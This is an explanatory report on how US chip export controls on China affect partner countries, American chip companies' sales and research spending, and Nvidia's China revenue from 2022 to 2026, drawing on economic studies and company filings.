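# How US technology restrictions on China affect partner countries, chip industries and Chinese AI

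## What the restrictions cover and what counts as a side effect

Since 2018 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced computer chips, the machines that make them and the software used to design them. The restrictions are export controls, rules that forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad or require a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Until 2022 they mostly targeted named Chinese companies, especially the telecommunications manufacturer Huawei. In October 2022 BIS extended them to whole classes of chips and machines, because these chips are used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Critics say the policy strains relations with partner countries and weakens the chip companies that lose Chinese customers, while China still advances in AI that needs less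 computing power. Supporters say it slows China's military and its AI industry, and that these benefits outweigh the harms.

### Who makes what

Making an AI chip takes four broad steps, and no country commands all of them.

The first step in making a chip is designing its circuits, which companies such as Nvidia and AMD do without owning factories. The United States accounts for 51% of chip design worldwide and 68% of design software and licensed circuit blocks, according to industry figures in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025).

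A chip factory also needs machines to build circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon, called a wafer. According to *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government report, one machine deposits a thin film, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it with light, an etching machine removes the unprotected film, and another implants atoms that change how well the silicon conducts. American companies hold 47% of the market for such equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make the older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

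China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States together have nearly 90% of the world's chip fabrication capacity, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Taiwan leads in advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating in AI, while South Korea leads in memory and China in older, "mature" logic, according to *The Chip Landscape* (2025), a summary of the OECD's data. There is also a gap in investment at the advanced end. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates Nvidia's chips, spent $40.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, against $7.3 billion at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

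An AI processor also needs memory and packaging. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes much of the rest. Packaging joins the memory and processor in one unit, and capacity for TSMC's packaging method has been in short supply since demand for AI surged in 2023.

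The United States is therefore strong in chip design and chipmaking machines but weak in manufacturing, with 10% of world fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging. The US government can block an Nvidia sale to China by itself. It needs either another government's consent or a rule that applies abroad to stop a Taiwanese factory from making a Chinese design or a Dutch company from selling China a lithography machine.

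### How a control works

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives a technical description of each product on it. The seller must apply for a licence if a chip meets the description and the control applies to its destination. BIS reviews applications for the most advanced chips with a "presumption of denial", though it can still approve them case by case.

A separate control, the Entity List, names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Selling to them requires a licence, even for many goods that other buyers in the same country can buy freely. BIS's usual policy is to refuse licences for the most sensitive goods, but the exceptions have been large. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites licences worth over $100 billion for exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. Actual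 shipments may have been much smaller, because a licence only sets a maximum. The list covers named organisations, so a business sold by a listed company can fall outside it. Huawei sold its phone business, Honor, to a Chinese state-backed group in November 2020. BIS did not list the new owner's company, and Honor resumed buying American technology.

The foreign direct product rule, the part of the restrictions that most concerns partner countries, determines when a product made abroad falls under US export law (BIS, *Foreign-Direct Product Rules*, 2022). This depends on whether the product was made with US technology or software, or in a plant built with them, and on where it is going or who is involved.

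Since BIS widened the rule in 2020, TSMC has needed an American licence to deliver processors that it makes in Taiwan to Huawei's designs. The rule applies because TSMC's production lines contain American machines and the customer is Huawei, even if the chips never enter the United States and no American company sells them. Lawyers call such a rule extraterritorial because it applies one country's law to the conduct of companies in another. It is also hard to enforce. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei still had its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC by using other design firms as intermediaries. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the US government had ordered TSMC to stop shipping such chips to China.

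### How the rules score a chip

To decide which chips are too powerful to sell freely, BIS uses a score called total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. Each step counts as two operations, hence the 2, so in practice one multiplies the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet by the number of bits. The official example is a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second: 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is exactly the main threshold in the rules of October 2023.

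Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is more than three times the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion and scores about 2,400.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the limits. The rules include a lower band of controlled chips, which starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density (TPP per square millimetre) of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, and because its silicon is as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, its density is about 2.9. Nvidia had also designed chips to avoid the first rules, from October 2022, which covered a chip only if it reached a TPP of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. It cut the exchange rate to 400, left most of the computing power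 alone, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800 until BIS dropped the data-rate condition a year later.

The score is a rough measure. It counts peak arithmetic and ignores memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model answers users' questions, a task the H20 does well. The score also depends on the number format. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares Nvidia's strongest chip, the B300, with the strongest chip it could export under the controls. The B300's TPP was 23.6 times that of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could export at first, and 3.54 times that of the H200, which Washington approved later. Those ratios use the B300's 4-bit score because the rules take a chip's highest score. In 8-bit arithmetic the B300 scores 36,000, and the ratios fall to about 15 and 2.3.

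### From Huawei to remote access

The Congressional Research Service's chronology covers the main changes to the restrictions up to 2025. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, details the latest change.

- May 2019: The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List.
- May and August 2020: BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei.
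- December 2020: BIS added SMIC to the Entity List.
- October 2022: BIS restricted advanced AI chips, and machines for making advanced chips, for China as a whole.
- Early 2023: Washington negotiated terms with Japan and the Netherlands for similar controls on their machines.
- October 2023: BIS closed the gap that the A800 and H800 had used and extended the chip controls to dozens of other countries.
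- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory, widened the foreign direct product rule to more machines and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Trump administration set aside in May.
- April 2025: The Trump administration required a licence for the H20, then approved sales that summer.
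- September 2025: BIS announced the end of the standing permission under which Samsung and SK Hynix equipped their factories in China.
- December 2025: Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.
- November 2026: BIS required a licence for AI chips bound for data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

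The restrictions have generally tightened, "albeit in fits and starts", as Morrison Foerster put it. Because policy has sometimes reversed course, a study that ends in 2023 measures different policies from one that covers 2025.

### What the controls are for

BIS gave its reasons for the controls in the rules themselves. In 2023 it wrote that they restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". It said advanced chips help to develop nuclear and other advanced weapons, both directly through supercomputers and through AI models trained on the chips. The December 2024 rule added an industrial aim, which was to "impair the capability" of certain countries and organisations to produce advanced chips. In November 2026, BIS (2026) described its newest rule as a way to stop Chinese customers from getting around the controls by renting computing power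 in third countries.

Supporters of the controls start from military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of putting commercial technology to military use. They argue that because a civilian buyer may pass a chip or its output to the army, a promise of civilian use offers little protection, and the control has to cover the technology itself. Supporters also deny that the controls pushed China into building its own chip industry, since Beijing set itself the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain in 2014, four years before the American tightening began. In their view, freer sales would fill the gaps that Chinese producers cannot yet fill. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that shows such a gap in AI chips, with Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and projected to fall to 2.2% in 2027. China also reportedly asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth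 memory during the 2025 trade talks, which suggests that the controls were holding it back.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the controls, sets a second standard by treating American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing as a matter of national security. BIS accordingly wrote that it had tried not to undercut that leadership. When a member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones, the agency answered that it shared the concern about controls that only one country imposes. Damage to the domestic industry would therefore count against the policy by the law's own standard.

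### Three claims and what each must be compared with

A side effect is a consequence of the controls outside these aims. Critics' claims about the controls concern partner countries, chip industries at home and Chinese AI. Each claim compares what happened with what would have happened without the controls, an unobserved course of events that economists call the counterfactual.

The claim that the controls alienate partners rests on the extraterritorial rule and on lost sales. The argument is that when a Dutch or South Korean company loses Chinese business because of a decision made in Washington, its government resents the loss or starts looking for suppliers outside American reach. Partners have complained, and the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from allies and industry. But partner governments also quarrel with Washington over tariffs and defence, and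 they have their own security worries about China, so the claim needs evidence that the controls themselves changed how these governments act.

Critics argue that the restrictions hurt the US chip industry because companies lose Chinese revenue, spend less on research, and fall behind foreign rivals that take over their customers. Industry totals don't show a decline. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) reports that US companies sold $425 billion worth of chips in 2025, or 53.4% of the world market, their highest share since 1984, and spent a record $76.8 billion on research. LaRocca works for the American chipmakers' association, which has no obvious motive to understate the harm from export controls. But those sales came during an AI boom, and the industry may still have sold less than it would have without the restrictions.

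The apparent effect of the controls on US exports of chipmaking machines to China depends on the comparison used. These exports fell by 38% from 2021 to 2024, from $6.8 billion to $4.2 billion. The steepest drop, to $5.1 billion, came in 2022, when the October rules were in force for less than three months. From 2022 to 2024, the exports fell by 18%, while chipmakers' capital spending worldwide fell by 15%. The similar declines do not prove that the 2022 rules had almost no effect, because Chinese factories may have been buying more from non-US suppliers in those years, and the export figures leave out machines that American companies ship to China from third countries.

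The claim about Chinese AI is that developers there may learn to train good language models with fewer or weaker chips, and that many military and industrial uses of AI may never have needed the best chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues lean toward this view. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and used better software to compensate for the slower links between them, and to Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad during the Industrial Revolution. DeepSeek is ambiguous evidence, however, because the H800 was an American chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023. Chinese AI might also have progressed faster without the controls. The more efficient training methods count as a side effect only if the controls spurred them. If Chinese engineers would have found them anyway, they instead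 show a limit on what chip controls can achieve.

Researchers use two statistical methods to estimate the missing comparison. One, the event study, uses share prices. The researcher works out how a company's shares normally move with the market, then looks at the days around an announcement. Suppose the shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. If the market falls by 1% on the day of a new rule and the shares fall by 5%, the expected fall was 1.2%, and the researcher attributes the remaining 3.8%, called the "abnormal return", to the rule. The method is quick, but it measures the loss investors expect, which may differ from the company's eventual loss. It also assumes that investors had not already heard about the rule. BIS often takes months to prepare a rule, and news of it gets out, so part of the fall may come before the days under study.

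A difference-in-differences study compares how two groups change over time. For example, it might compare American suppliers that sold to Chinese companies before the US added those companies to the Entity List with similar suppliers that did not. If sales at the exposed firms grow by 5% after the listing and sales at the others grow by 12%, the estimated effect is minus 7 percentage points. This estimate assumes that both groups would have grown at the same pace without the listing. The AI boom makes that assumption harder to defend, because it has enriched some chip companies far more than others. The comparison also overstates the loss if the unexposed firms pick up business that the exposed ones lost, because the same sale then counts twice, once as a loss and once as a gain.

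Neither method helps much with partner governments, which have no share price and no comparable government that the restrictions left unaffected. The evidence has to come from their actions: the licences they refused, the laws they passed and the suppliers they chose. Judging the Dutch and Japanese governments by their complaints alone would miss that both introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023.

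## Lost Chinese sales and research spending at US chip companies

Critics argue that export controls weaken American chip companies by reducing their research budgets. On this view, lost Chinese sales reduce profit and then research spending, so the next products are weaker and rivals take part of the market, which cuts sales again. Kirti Gupta and colleagues call the worst case a "death spiral" in *Collateral Damage*, a memo from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

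The argument starts with fixed costs, as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, explained in *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023). A chip costs a lot to develop but comparatively little to produce. If a design costs $1 billion and the company sells 10 million chips, each chip has to earn back $100 of the design cost. If Chinese buyers account for a fifth of those sales and the company loses them all, each remaining chip has to earn back $125. China is a large enough market for this to matter in practice. It bought 31.4% of the world's chips in 2022, and American companies supplied 53.4% of what it bought.

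Lost sales can reduce research even at a company with plenty of cash. A new design is worth less when fewer customers can buy it, so some projects may not be profitable without Chinese sales.

None of these steps is automatic, however. A company with a waiting list can sell the same chips to other customers and lose almost nothing. Lower profit need not reduce research, since a company can borrow, pay its shareholders less or cut staff outside research. Cutting research reduces a company's market share only if the cancelled work would have produced something buyers wanted and a rival can sell them an alternative.

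### What happened to American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study revised in February 2025, provides the most detailed evidence on the early steps. The researchers began with 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had put on its Entity List or on two related lists, one for military buyers and one for buyers it could not verify. They looked for American suppliers in a database from FactSet, a financial data company, which uses filings, press releases and news reports to record who sells to whom. They could identify suppliers for only 92 of the 732, so the findings rest on a minority of the listed organisations.

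Their event study covers 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which BIS listed a customer of an American company. Over the 20 trading days after the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% relative to their expected path. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 suppliers together lost about $130 billion. The results varied widely. In a quarter of the cases the shares fell by more than 8%, and in another quarter they did at least 2.4% better than expected.

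The researchers compared 126 affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after. Relative to those firms, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. The revenue estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly 3% to 14%. Operating profit relative to assets fell by about a quarter of its usual level. Banks also lent these companies less and charged them more. Capital spending (on buildings and equipment) did not fall significantly.

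The suppliers did not make up for the lost customers. Many also stopped selling to Chinese companies that BIS had not listed, perhaps because those companies might pass the goods on or be listed next. Based on the study's regression coefficients, the suppliers took on about 40% fewer new Chinese customers. (The study's text gives a fall of 60% to 68%, which the coefficients do not support.) Within three years, they had not gained customers in the United States, Europe or friendly Asian countries. The researchers counted customers, not orders, so they would have missed existing customers buying more. But revenue fell, so any extra orders did not make up for the lost sales.

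It is uncertain how much of this applies to chip companies, because the sample includes makers of many kinds of electronics and industrial machinery. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) traced American suppliers through the same database and classed only 32% of them as chip companies. The largest wave of affected suppliers in their data came in May 2019, when BIS listed Huawei.

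Crosignani and colleagues use company accounts that end in 2022 and study the listings of particular buyers, so very little can be learned from their results about the broader rules of October 2022. Gupta and colleagues misread the 2.5% fall as the market's response to those rules. Their memo also reports that the main American index of chip shares fell by 8% after the October 2022 announcement and by 3% after the rules were tightened a year later, and then recovered. These figures are not adjusted for movements in the rest of the market.

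The New York Fed study's main comparison of company accounts may also make its estimates larger by leaving out 17 suppliers whose share prices were hurt more by a later listing of a customer than by the first. The study reports similar but noisier results with those suppliers included.

In a study for the European Commission, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found in trade data that American chip exports fell significantly after the controls, while other countries exported more chipmaking machines. But customs figures cover only a small part of the industry, because many American companies' chips are made in Asia and shipped from there. In 2024, the United States exported $57.0 billion worth of chips, while American companies sold $318.2 billion worth.

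### Research budgets and patents

Critics cite the study by Crosignani and colleagues for the harm to American companies, but it did not measure research spending, on which their argument depends. Liu and colleagues measured research spending as well as share prices, revenue and employment. They found a 2.7% abnormal fall in the American suppliers' share prices in the eleven trading days around the first news of a listing, close to the New York Fed figure. The suppliers' revenue and employment later fell too.

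Research spending as a share of sales did not change at these suppliers, so a supplier whose sales fell spent less on research than it otherwise would have. At a constant share, an 8.6% fall in revenue means 8.6% less money for research.

Liu and colleagues also found that the suppliers' patents lost value and that later patents cited them less often. Neither result proves that the inventions got worse. Patent value is based on the rise in the company's share price when the patent is granted, and an equally good invention is worth less to shareholders if the company can no longer sell it in China. Citations take years to build up, and the data end in 2023, only four years after the Huawei listing, so the counts are incomplete. This may affect the results more for companies with many patents, such as these suppliers.

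The results for whole industries are harder to interpret. In the suppliers' broad industries, research spending fell by about 1.5 percentage points as a share of sales, but revenue did not fall significantly, so lost Chinese sales cannot easily explain the research cut. The January 2025 draft is marked "very preliminary", and this finding is among those that most need rechecking.

Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a CSIS study confined to chip companies, came to the opposite conclusion. Schumacher read what managers at the 30 companies in the main American index of chip shares had told investors, and sorted the companies into those affected by the Huawei listing, those affected by the October 2022 rules, and the rest. He then compared research spending in the two years before each measure with the two years after it.

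| Measure | Research growth, affected companies | Research growth, other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | about 30% | about 30% |
| Chip rules, October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

After the Huawei listing, the affected companies also increased their patent filings by 21%, compared with 12% for the others. Patent offices publish applications only after 18 months, so Schumacher could not yet run the same test for 2022. He found no manager who reported a decline in innovation because of the controls.

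The 68% is not evidence that the controls helped. The October 2022 rules targeted AI chips just before the companies that made them had the largest boom in the industry's history. Schumacher himself gives this explanation and adds that governments were promising subsidies at the time. The two groups would have grown at different rates even without the rules, so the gap between them cannot measure the rules' effect. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, near the end of the study period, so it would miss any that had shrunk and dropped out.

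The result for 2019 is more informative, because the AI boom had not yet begun. Official figures are consistent with it. According to NCSES, the US government's statistical office for science and engineering, companies making chips and other electronic components spent $35.2 billion on research in the United States in 2019 and $47.4 billion in 2021. Makers of chip machinery increased their research spending from $4.5 billion to $5.3 billion over the same period. These totals rule out a collapse, but spending could still have grown more slowly at the companies that had supplied Huawei.

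*The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity* (Compton, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, applied a difference-in-differences test to the October 2022 rules and found no significant effect on research spending. A test that compares so few companies can easily miss a moderate effect.

### Why share prices can fall while research does not

A company's market value reflects all the profit that investors expect it to make in future, so it drops as soon as the company loses a customer, even if managers change nothing. At an illustrative discount rate of 8%, a loss of $857 million in market value corresponds to about $69 million less profit a year, indefinitely. A company can absorb that loss without cutting research, for example by lowering dividends or cutting jobs, and Crosignani and colleagues did find job cuts.

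Managers also have a reason to protect research, because a chip company that stops developing new products while its rivals continue will have little to sell in a few years, whatever happens in China. Schumacher adds that the leading chip companies have large market shares and high profits, which help them absorb a loss.

Crosignani and colleagues similarly interpret the steady capital spending as a sign that long-term investment opportunities had not changed much. That inference is weaker for research, because much of a chip designer's research budget is engineers' pay. A 6.6% cut in staff could have included research engineers without affecting capital spending.

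The studies also make different comparisons. The New York Fed study found that suppliers did worse than similar companies whose customers BIS had not listed. Schumacher found that chip companies spent more than they had two years earlier. Both findings can be true of the same company if it grew, but more slowly than it would have with its Chinese customers.

### The $14 billion estimate

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025, estimated that US chip companies would spend about $14 billion a year less on research if a full break with China ended all their chip sales there. Such a break is not current policy, and ITIF calls the scenario hypothetical.

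The calculation is short. Worldwide chip sales were $630.5 billion in 2024. China bought 24% of that, and American companies supplied 50.7% of China's share, which comes to $77 billion. ITIF assumed that companies spend 17.7% of their revenue on research:

$77 billion × 17.7% ≈ $14 billion.

A more general version allows for sales to other customers:

lost research = research share × lost Chinese sales × (1 − fraction resold elsewhere).

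ITIF set the last fraction at zero.

ITIF's inputs come from SIA's *2025 Factbook* (2025), a statistical summary by the American chipmakers' association, which also gives higher figures for both research spending and the Chinese market. The 17.7% research share is from a chart that compares countries using European data, but the same publication puts American chip companies' research spending at $70.0 billion on sales of $318.2 billion, or 22%. For the Chinese market, ITIF used the 24% share, or about $151 billion, but a regional breakdown puts China at $185.1 billion, and the regions in that breakdown add up exactly to the world total. With the larger market and the higher research share, a full break would reduce research spending by about $21 billion a year.

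ITIF also modelled partial losses of Chinese revenue. The smallest, 10%, is its estimate for controls that cover only named companies. The last column below shows the same calculation with the 22% research share.

| Chinese revenue lost | Lost sales | Less research at 17.7% | Less research at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
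| 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | $8.4 billion |
| 100% | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | $16.9 billion |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that research spending stays at a constant share of sales. ITIF considers this cautious because it expects the share to fall when revenue falls. But when sales dropped steeply in the slump of 2001 and 2002, research spending did not drop as steeply, so its share of sales rose. According to SIA, research spending tends to stay high regardless of the sales cycle.

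Still, research spending during a slump is a poor guide to what companies would do after permanently losing a market, because they keep their engineers through a bad year expecting customers to come back. After a full break with China, American companies would have sales of about $242 billion at 2024 levels. To keep spending $70 billion on research, they would have to permanently raise its share of sales from 22% to 29%. Some cut in research seems likely, though perhaps by a smaller percentage than the fall in sales. The best support for ITIF's assumption is Liu and colleagues' finding that suppliers kept spending a steady share of sales on research after losing customers.

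ITIF's assumption that companies find no other buyers also has some support. Crosignani and colleagues found that companies had not replaced their lost customers within three years. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a study for the US Census Bureau, Basker and Kamal (2026) looked at American exporters after Washington restricted sales to Russia in 2014. The affected companies did not redirect their goods. They exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. This spillover is more striking because Russia was a much smaller market for American technology than China, but the study covers exporters in general and a period before the AI boom.

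For a complete break with China, though, it is too pessimistic to assume that US companies could resell none of the chips elsewhere. SIA counts a chip as sold to China when an electronics maker there buys it, even if the finished phone or laptop then goes to a customer in Europe or America. If Chinese factories could no longer get American chips, some of that assembly would move to other countries, and US companies would sell the chips there instead.

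Lastly, ITIF assumed that Washington would not use the foreign direct product rule, so companies abroad could take over the lost sales. It divided the $77 billion among them by their 2022 share of the world market, with $20.6 billion going to South Korean companies, $15.3 billion to European ones and only $9.1 billion to Chinese ones. But BIS already uses the rule. The rule does not restore American companies' revenue, so the $14 billion would stand. It would affect market share, however, because rivals that also cannot sell to China would have no extra income to spend on research. ITIF projects that five years after a full break, the American share of world chip sales would be 38% instead of 48%, but part of that gap comes from sales that the rule might block.

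Disagreements over the controls often center on how they affect US chip companies. In *Back & Forth 5*, a CSIS debate, Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, argued that controls harm the companies whose technology they are supposed to protect. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS conceded the lost sales but replied that a company's position relative to its competitors matters more. They saw a greater danger that foreign suppliers would fill the gap, help China catch up and leave American companies facing Chinese products in other markets. This is a reason to get allies to join the controls, but it is a weaker defense of the controls where allies have not joined or where the replacement supplier is Chinese.

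### AI demand outside China

Defenders of the controls respond that AI demand elsewhere has absorbed what American companies could no longer sell to China. The totals are consistent with this. American chip sales rose from $318.2 billion in 2024 to $425 billion in 2025. That increase of $107 billion is larger than the $77 billion in sales that ITIF estimates a full break with China would remove. ITIF had expected American sales to reach about $396 billion after five years without any break, but they passed that level in the first year.

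Growth has continued in 2026. LaRocca cites a forecast of $1.5 trillion in worldwide chip sales for the year, nearly double the $795.6 billion of 2025. According to SEMI (2026), the trade association for the chip supply chain, worldwide sales of chipmaking machines grew by 15% in 2025 to $135.1 billion, partly because manufacturers were adding capacity for AI.

Rising sales do not prove that other customers replaced the Chinese ones, since companies might have sold to both if they could have made more chips. While TSMC's packaging lines are full, a designer that cannot sell a processor to China can sell one to an American data centre instead, and loses little. Once the lines have spare capacity, the designer could have filled both orders, so it loses the Chinese sale. The argument that other customers replaced Chinese ones is therefore persuasive for AI chips as long as packaging is scarce.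 It would be much weaker if AI spending slowed and companies still could not sell to China.

In 2025, research spending rose 10%, from $70.0 billion to $76.8 billion, while sales rose 34%, so research fell from 22% of sales to 18%. Each additional $100 of revenue came with only about $6 of additional research. If research fell at the same rate when revenue was lost, losing $77 billion in Chinese sales would reduce it by about $5 billion rather than $14 billion. One boom year is weak evidence, because companies cannot hire engineers as fast as orders arrive. SIA attributed a similar fall in the research share in 2020 and 2021 to faster sales growth than expected. Still, the 2025 figures suggest that research follows revenue only loosely in the short run, in either direction.

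Companies without AI products have had much less sales growth to offset the loss of Chinese customers. In 2024, worldwide sales of memory chips rose by 79% and sales of logic chips by 21%. Sales of analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and voltage, fell by 2%. Simple components such as single transistors fell by 13%, and microcontrollers, the small processors in cars and appliances, fell by 22%. Asianet Newsable's *Global semiconductor sales poised to hit $1 trillion in 2026* reports that logic sales grew by 40% and memory sales by 35% in 2025. Together with the 2024 figures, these rates imply that sales of all other chips combined grew by about 7%.

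These are worldwide figures for products and do not isolate the effect of the controls. Most microcontrollers are not advanced enough to fall under the chip rules, and their sales would have suffered in 2024 anyway. The figures do show that the AI boom did not reach every part of the industry. Companies that had sold phone or network chips to Huawei could not replace those orders with sales of AI processors if they did not make any. Gupta and colleagues forecast that Qualcomm, which designs phone chips, might lose more than $10 billion of revenue in 2024 because Huawei no longer needed its processors. The most useful missing evidence would be each such company's research spending since 2022, compared with that of similar companies that had few Chinese customers.

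### What the CHIPS Act offsets

The US government has also subsidized the industry. The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, two months before the chip rules, provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the United States. It also created a tax credit for building and equipping chip factories there. In July 2025, Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35% of the investment, according to Converge Digest's *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments*.

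American chip companies spent $49.5 billion on plant and equipment in 2024. If all of it had qualified for a 35% tax credit, they would have saved about $17 billion, slightly more than the research spending they would lose in ITIF's scenario of a full break with China. The actual saving is smaller because factories outside the United States do not qualify.

But most of this support goes to companies that build factories, while the AI chip controls most directly affect designers such as Nvidia and AMD, which don't build them. A credit for factory equipment helps these designers only indirectly, if at all. Some of it goes to foreign manufacturers with American plants. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix joined SEMI in asking Congress to extend the credit, as did Intel, Texas Instruments and the toolmakers KLA and Lam Research. The industry has also asked Congress to expand the credit to cover chip design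 and research.

Factory subsidies can help companies such as Texas Instruments, which make their own analog chips and have gained less from AI, but they do not create demand to replace lost sales. Crosignani and colleagues suggested pairing the controls with policies that raise domestic demand for the restricted products. Macchiavelli is wary of going further because he fears that public money would go to manufacturers well behind the leaders, such as Intel.

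## Nvidia's sales to China from 2022 to 2026

Nvidia is the best-documented test of the argument that AI demand elsewhere makes up for lost Chinese sales. It designs the chips that the controls most directly target, and it has reported amounts for nearly every stage of the dispute. Some of the lost sales result from Chinese rather than US policy, because the Chinese government has twice kept out chips that the US government had allowed.

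### The A800, H800 and H20

In August 2022, a few weeks before the general rules of October, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 there instead. BIS extended the licence requirement to those two chips in October 2023, and Nvidia then sold China the much weaker H20.

Its Chinese revenue still grew, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report.

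| Year ending in late January | Revenue from customers based in China | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the year to January 2025, the first full year under the October 2023 rules. Up to the end of that year, the controls had changed what Nvidia sold in China more than how much it earned there, although it would probably have earned more by selling its best chips.

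These figures are only a rough guide to AI chips in China, partly because they include gaming products. Nvidia also switched in late 2025 from counting revenue by shipping destination to counting it by the direct customer's headquarters, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). A Chinese company's order for a data centre in Malaysia can therefore count as Chinese revenue, while a server that a Chinese company buys from a Taiwanese manufacturer counts as Taiwanese.

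### The H20 licence requirement and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads its memory), which the TPP score does not measure.

Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, and a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 chips it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had promised to buy. It also reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 orders that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Adding the charge to the lost sales would exaggerate the harm, because the charge is money Nvidia had already spent or committed, while the lost sales are revenue, only part of which it would have kept as profit.

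The Trump administration changed its mind that summer. It began granting H20 licences in August and said the US government would take 15% of the revenue from the sales. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The new licences brought in very little revenue. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and the Chinese government then restricted purchases. Game Industry Library (2025), summarising Nvidia's filing for the quarter to October 2025, gives about $50 million of H20 revenue under the licences. A 15% share of that would be $7.5 million.

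In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia, by offering China degraded products, had broken the conditions on which China approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Those conditions included fair treatment of Chinese customers. US controls required Nvidia to degrade the products, so the company faced a possible penalty in China for complying with American law.

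### The H200, case-by-case licences and the tariff

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. This was a much larger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200's total processing performance is about 6.7 times as high. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing H200 license applications case by case, subject to security conditions, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

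The government now took its share as a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the licences require each chip to be inspected in the United States before it goes to China, so each chip incurs a 25% US import tariff. Nvidia (2026) said in its report for the quarter to July 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

The tariff reduces Nvidia's profit on H200 sales to China but doesn't eliminate it. Nvidia's average gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to produce. If the H200 earned that margin and customs officials valued it at its sale price, the tariff would cut the gross profit on a $100 sale from $75 to $50. Because so much profit would remain, the tariff alone can't explain why Nvidia sold so few.

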